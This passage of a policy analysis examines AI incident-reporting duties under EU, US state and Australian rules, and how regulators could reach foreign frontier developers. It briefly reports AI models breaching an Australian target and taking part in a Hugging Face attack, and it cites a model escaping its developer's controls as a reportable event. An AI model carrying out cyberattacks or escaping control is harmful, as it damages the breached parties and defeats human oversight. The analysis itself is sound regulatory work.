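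The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding, and neither makes clear how serious a breach must be. The code also doesn't make clear whether the duty covers models that a company has never sold. The Australian breach involved an experimental model that OpenAI used only internally, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The main model in the Hugging Face attack was also internal, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, took part too. Its involvement probably gave the AI Office a stronger case for requiring a report.

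A developer can gain as much from a narrow reading of the rules as from moving to another jurisdiction. Suppose the example developer's unreleased model breaks into a German company's website and copies passwords. Under the broad reading, the developer must report the breach within five days if it has signed the code. Under the narrow reading, it has nothing to report, just as if it had moved to a country with no incident law, but it doesn't have to move its servers or give up any customers. Its only risk is that the Commission or a court will disagree.

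This isn't regulatory arbitrage, because the developer hasn't rearranged anything. Whether it is non-compliance depends on which reading is right. The 2026 cases don't prove that OpenAI chose a reading to avoid a report. The company searched 50 petabytes of old records to find earlier incidents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, so it may not have known about some of them for months. But after finding the Australian breach, it waited about four weeks to tell the government. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, agreed that it should have been much faster.

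The informal contacts show that the AI Office can learn about an incident without a formal report. But informal briefings have no deadline or required contents, and a developer can stop giving them. The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October and may open formal investigations in December or January, according to unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg, as reported in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. A decision might clarify the duty for every developer.

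The American definitions, which mostly require actual harm, would also exclude many of these events. The states' reporting duties apply only to models above a compute threshold, and no public data confirms that the main model in the Hugging Face attack passed it. LawAI recommends that California require reports of events an engineer can observe, such as a model escaping its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack, whether or not anyone is hurt. It also recommends applying the duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training.

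A wider definition would produce more reports, and an office as small as DIGIT might struggle to read them all. LawAI's proposal to include near misses would add the most reports. Even so, a list of observable events would give companies less room to argue than a test of "materially increased catastrophic risk". LawAI also proposes requiring developers to run reasonable systems for detecting incidents, since they can't report incidents they don't detect.

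Australia does not yet require companies to disclose breaches involving AI. The government has accepted a review's recommendations for immediate incident reporting and a regulator that can impose sanctions, and it plans legislation next year, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

### Developers with no local office

New York's courts can generally hear cases about business done in the state, so they can reach a developer that has customers there but no office. Collecting the money may be harder. American states must enforce one another's judgments for unpaid taxes, and a judgment for an unpaid assessment looks much like a tax judgment. But the Supreme Court has historically made an exception for penal judgments, so a Texas court might enforce the assessment but not the daily penalty.

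Courts in other countries are even less likely to enforce a New York penalty. The state could instead ask its own courts to seize money that New York customers owe the developer, or to stop the developer's sales. Either threat works best against companies that earn a lot in the state.

The EU requires foreign developers to appoint a representative, and it also relies on similar leverage. *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that the Commission fined the Chinese online marketplace AliExpress €550 million under the Digital Services Act in July 2026. AliExpress wants to keep its European customers, so it has a strong reason to obey.

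Some companies deny that the law applies to them. In January 2025 DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

If a foreign developer ignores such an order, officials can turn to the companies that distribute its product locally, much as port inspectors check foreign-registered ships. The Commission has begun to do this with apps that make fake nude images. On 2 December 2026, when an EU ban on them took effect, it asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep the apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission could ask app stores similar questions about a chatbot whose developer had never notified its model.

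New York's Department of Financial Services also supervises banks and insurers. If its powers allow, it could tell them to check the public list of registered developers before buying from a large frontier developer. An unregistered developer would then risk losing some of the state's richest customers, and the department would not have to collect a penalty from abroad.

None of this works well against a foreign developer that gives away its model's weights and sells nothing. The developer has no local income to seize, and copies of the model keep circulating after a website removes the original. A New York company may offer the model as a paid service, but it isn't a frontier developer under the act because it didn't train the model. A legislature could require large hosting companies to identify who trained each advanced model they offer and whether the developer has registered. Officials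 would then know which filings were missing, even if they couldn't compel a foreign developer to send them.
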